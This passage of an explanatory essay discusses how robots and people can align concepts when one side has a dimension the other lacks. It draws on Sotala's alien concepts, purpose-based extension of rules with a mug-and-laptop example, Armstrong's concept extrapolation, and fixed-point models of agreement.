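If the robot detects no steam, the probability that the mug is hot is still 0.30. The robot should therefore treat a mug as hot when it detects steam, but it should not hand a mug to a child just because it detects none. It can rely on a cue alone only when the remaining uncertainty would not change what it should do.

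The correlation also has to hold where the robot works. A lid stops the steam without cooling the coffee, so a robot that had learned to treat "no steam" as "cold" would make the same kind of mistake as one that avoids blue mats. The robot should store an uncertain estimate of temperature, with steam as one piece of evidence, so that it could stop relying on steam when it sees a lid.

Kira proposes something similar for transferred concepts, but did not test it. The sender could leave a property in the table even if the receiving robot cannot sense it, instead of deleting it. The receiver could then infer that a brown apple is probably wrinkled, even if it cannot detect wrinkles.

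Kira tested how two robots can communicate about an object when they do not share all dimensions. One robot had to identify one of three objects by naming a single property. It chose a property that distinguished the object from the others and that the second robot could also detect. The second robot picked the right object 71% of the time, compared with at most 45% when the first always named the same property. A user can do the same with a robot that cannot sense temperature by asking for "the mug with the blue lid" instead of "the hot one". The robot can then find the right mug, but to learn that the coffee is too hot for a child, it still needs a thermometer or an answer from someone who knows.

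### A flat rule in a world with height

The robot may instead have a dimension that people lack. Sotala (2015), in *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, imagines an AI that starts with human concepts and later gains new dimensions by acquiring new senses or ways of thinking. Something could then meet every human criterion for a concept and still differ from what people would have wanted if they had known about the new dimension.

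Sotala imagines a flat world in which a rectangle marks an area as permitted or forbidden. Its inhabitants then discover that the world also has height. The original drawing does not show whether the rectangle extends upwards forever or has a roof. Landowners faced this problem when aeroplanes appeared. Property boundaries on a map did not determine whether a pilot needed permission to fly over a field, and courts and legislators eventually limited ownership to a certain height.

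It might seem that convexity could settle the matter, since natural concepts are supposed to be convex. It cannot, as a short argument shows. Let C be a convex permitted region with n dimensions, and let h be the added dimension, with h = 0 in every case people have considered. C can be extended in at least three ways:

- C × ℝ, a column with no top or bottom
- C × [a, b], a slab from height a to height b, where a ≤ 0 ≤ b
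- a tapering solid, made up of all the straight lines from C to a single point above it

The column, the slab and the tapering solid are all convex. If two points both lie in the column, or both in the slab, any point between them has a position in C and a height between theirs, so it lies in the same shape. The tapering solid is the smallest convex region that contains both C and the tip. At h = 0, all three shapes are identical to C, so no case from the flat world could distinguish them.

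Suppose C is a rectangle with x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 2, the slab extends from height 0 to 0.6, and the solid tapers to a tip at height 1 above the centre.

| Point (x, y, h) | Column | Slab | Tapering solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0.5) | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| (0.5, 1, 0.5) | permitted | permitted | not permitted |
| (2, 1, 0.8) | permitted | not permitted | permitted |
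| (2, 1, 2) | permitted | not permitted | not permitted |

The nearest-prototype rule does choose among them, but for a poor reason. It always produces the column because the prototypes happen to lie in one plane, not because anyone decided that height was irrelevant. If every prototype has h = 0, raising a case to height h adds the same amount, wh², to its squared distance from each prototype, so the nearest prototype stays the same whatever the weight w. A robot with permission to slide a mug anywhere on part of the desk would conclude that it may also hold the mug at any height above that part.

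A cautious robot could permit only what every possible extension permits. Since the slab can be arbitrarily thin, this leaves only the original plane, and the robot could never lift the mug. For a forbidden area, a cautious robot would do the opposite and extend the area into a column, forbidding every height. Caution is therefore a reasonable temporary policy, but the robot would not learn from it what people meant.

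### Extending a concept by its purpose

Sotala proposed an answer two days later. *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (Sotala, 2015) argues that concepts are tools for obtaining rewards, so an AI that gains a dimension should redraw its concepts in whatever way best serves the rewards it had before. One example of concepts organized around rewards comes from a network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games, which represented game states with similar expected rewards close together, even when they looked quite different on the screen.

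Sotala guesses that people decided whether planes could fly over private land in roughly this way. A plane high above a field does the owner no harm, requiring permission from every landowner would make flying nearly impossible, and a ban would have been hard to enforce before radar. A new dimension doesn't always cause trouble, either. Children who learn to distinguish volume from height rarely have to rethink their values, because few of those values depend on the difference.

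The proposal does well on a simple case with the mug. Suppose a robot has a map of the desk without heights, and its user has forbidden a rectangle around the laptop. If the purpose is to keep coffee off the laptop, the robot can work out what should happen above the desk. Ignoring air resistance, coffee that spills from height h in a mug moving sideways at speed v lands

v√(2h/g)

further along, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At half a metre per second, this is 10 centimetres from a height of 20 centimetres, and 20 centimetres from a height of 80. The forbidden region should therefore widen with height. This shape is also convex, because the margin grows more and more slowly, and it matches the rectangle at the level of the desk.

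If the user had forbidden the same rectangle to keep room for papers, the robot would need to avoid only the space just above the desk. The purpose determines how high the forbidden region extends, which convexity alone does not. But the robot has to know the purpose, and it cannot infer that from the rectangle alone.

The purpose behind a rule can have the same gap as the rule. Suppose the user wants the laptop to stay dry and has only thought of visible drops. A robot with a humidity sensor finds that steam from the mug slightly raises the moisture inside the casing. Whether the laptop still counts as dry depends on a further purpose, presumably that it should keep working. Engineers can settle this by testing whether that much moisture damages a laptop. But a purpose such as a person's well-being or freedom may have no clearer purpose behind it.

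In the comments, Sotala agreed that specifying the right initial rewards remains a key problem, and noted that people form some concepts out of curiosity rather than for any particular reward. The proposal is a good way to extend rules whose purpose is known and testable, but the hardest part of the problem becomes specifying values instead of concepts.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Aligned AI, discusses a broader version of the problem in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An old concept may have one clear successor or several. Temperature, for example, became both a quantity in physics and the feeling of warmth. Armstrong thinks theory guarantees neither success nor failure at extending human values, and that researchers mostly have to find out by experiment whether it works.

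Armstrong's group has an AI generate several candidate meanings when features that used to occur together no longer do. In one example, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". Once the AI sees a smiling face with "sad" written on it, it should consider both the expression and the text as possible targets. The robot with the flat rule could likewise list the column, the slab and the tapering solid, then ask its user about a point that only some of them contain, such as (0.5, 1, 0.5). Either answer would rule out at least one candidate, but the user can answer only because people understand height.

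### Teaching people a dimension

If people lack the relevant dimension, the robot has to explain it before they can answer questions about it. Alignment could therefore also involve changing the person's representation, and Bobu and colleagues suggest robots that teach people new aspects of a task as a possible direction for future work. Suppose the robot's motors make a sound too high for people to hear, and the user's dog leaves the kitchen whenever the arm moves fast. The user has approved hundreds of fast carries, but those approvals contain no information about the sound. If the robot displays the sound's loudness as a number, the user can connect it with the dog's behaviour and set a limit. The user can reason about the sound without hearing it, just as people reason about mass without perceiving how it differs from weight.

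Some new concepts need less than this, because they are only new regions in a familiar space. The Korean word "jeong" can be described as if it were one of these, but it may not be. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, the AI researcher Been Kim describes it as a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. An English speaker already has the dimensions used in this description, but Kim argues that truly understanding the word would require learning a lot about Korean culture, and compares this with aligning people and machines. A short description may let someone use a concept in easy cases without supplying the dimensions that matter in hard ones.

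Chess provides experimental evidence that experts can learn from a machine's concepts. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles. All four did better the second time, but the study had only four players, and practice may account for part of the improvement. The players may also have combined familiar ideas in a new way instead of acquiring a new dimension.

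Gärdenfors and Warglien model communication more generally as a "meeting of minds", in which two people adjust what they have in mind in response to each other until neither has a reason to change it. The result is a fixed point, a state that another round of communication would not change. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists if the possible states form a closed, bounded and convex region and small changes in a state lead to small changes in the response.

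The theorem guarantees that an agreement exists, but not that the user and the robot will reach it. Suppose a user keeps correcting how far the mug stays from the laptop, and each correction turns a distance of d centimetres into 0.5d + 10. A distance that starts at 40 becomes 30, then 25, then 22.5, and approaches the fixed point at 20. But if each correction turns d into 40 − d, a distance that starts at 30 alternates between 30 and 10 forever, although 20 is still a fixed point.

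An agreement may also leave out something that matters. The user and the robot could agree on 20 centimetres while the user imagines the mug just above the desk and the robot plans to carry it at head height. Neither would have a reason to keep talking, because height never came up. The robot should therefore raise any dimension it represents that the user has not mentioned, at least when the value of that dimension would affect what the robot does.

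Freyd argued that the need to share knowledge shapes conceptual spaces, and that a structure with few dimensions and few values on each is especially easy to share. This suggests that simple dimensions are the most likely to remain in use after such conversations. A family might soon agree with its robot on "slow" and "level", and perhaps on a new word for carrying things in a way that upsets the dog. It would probably not adopt a scale with fifty degrees of motor noise, even if the robot could measure them all. The robot would then have to keep the finer scale for its own control and translate it into the family's few words.
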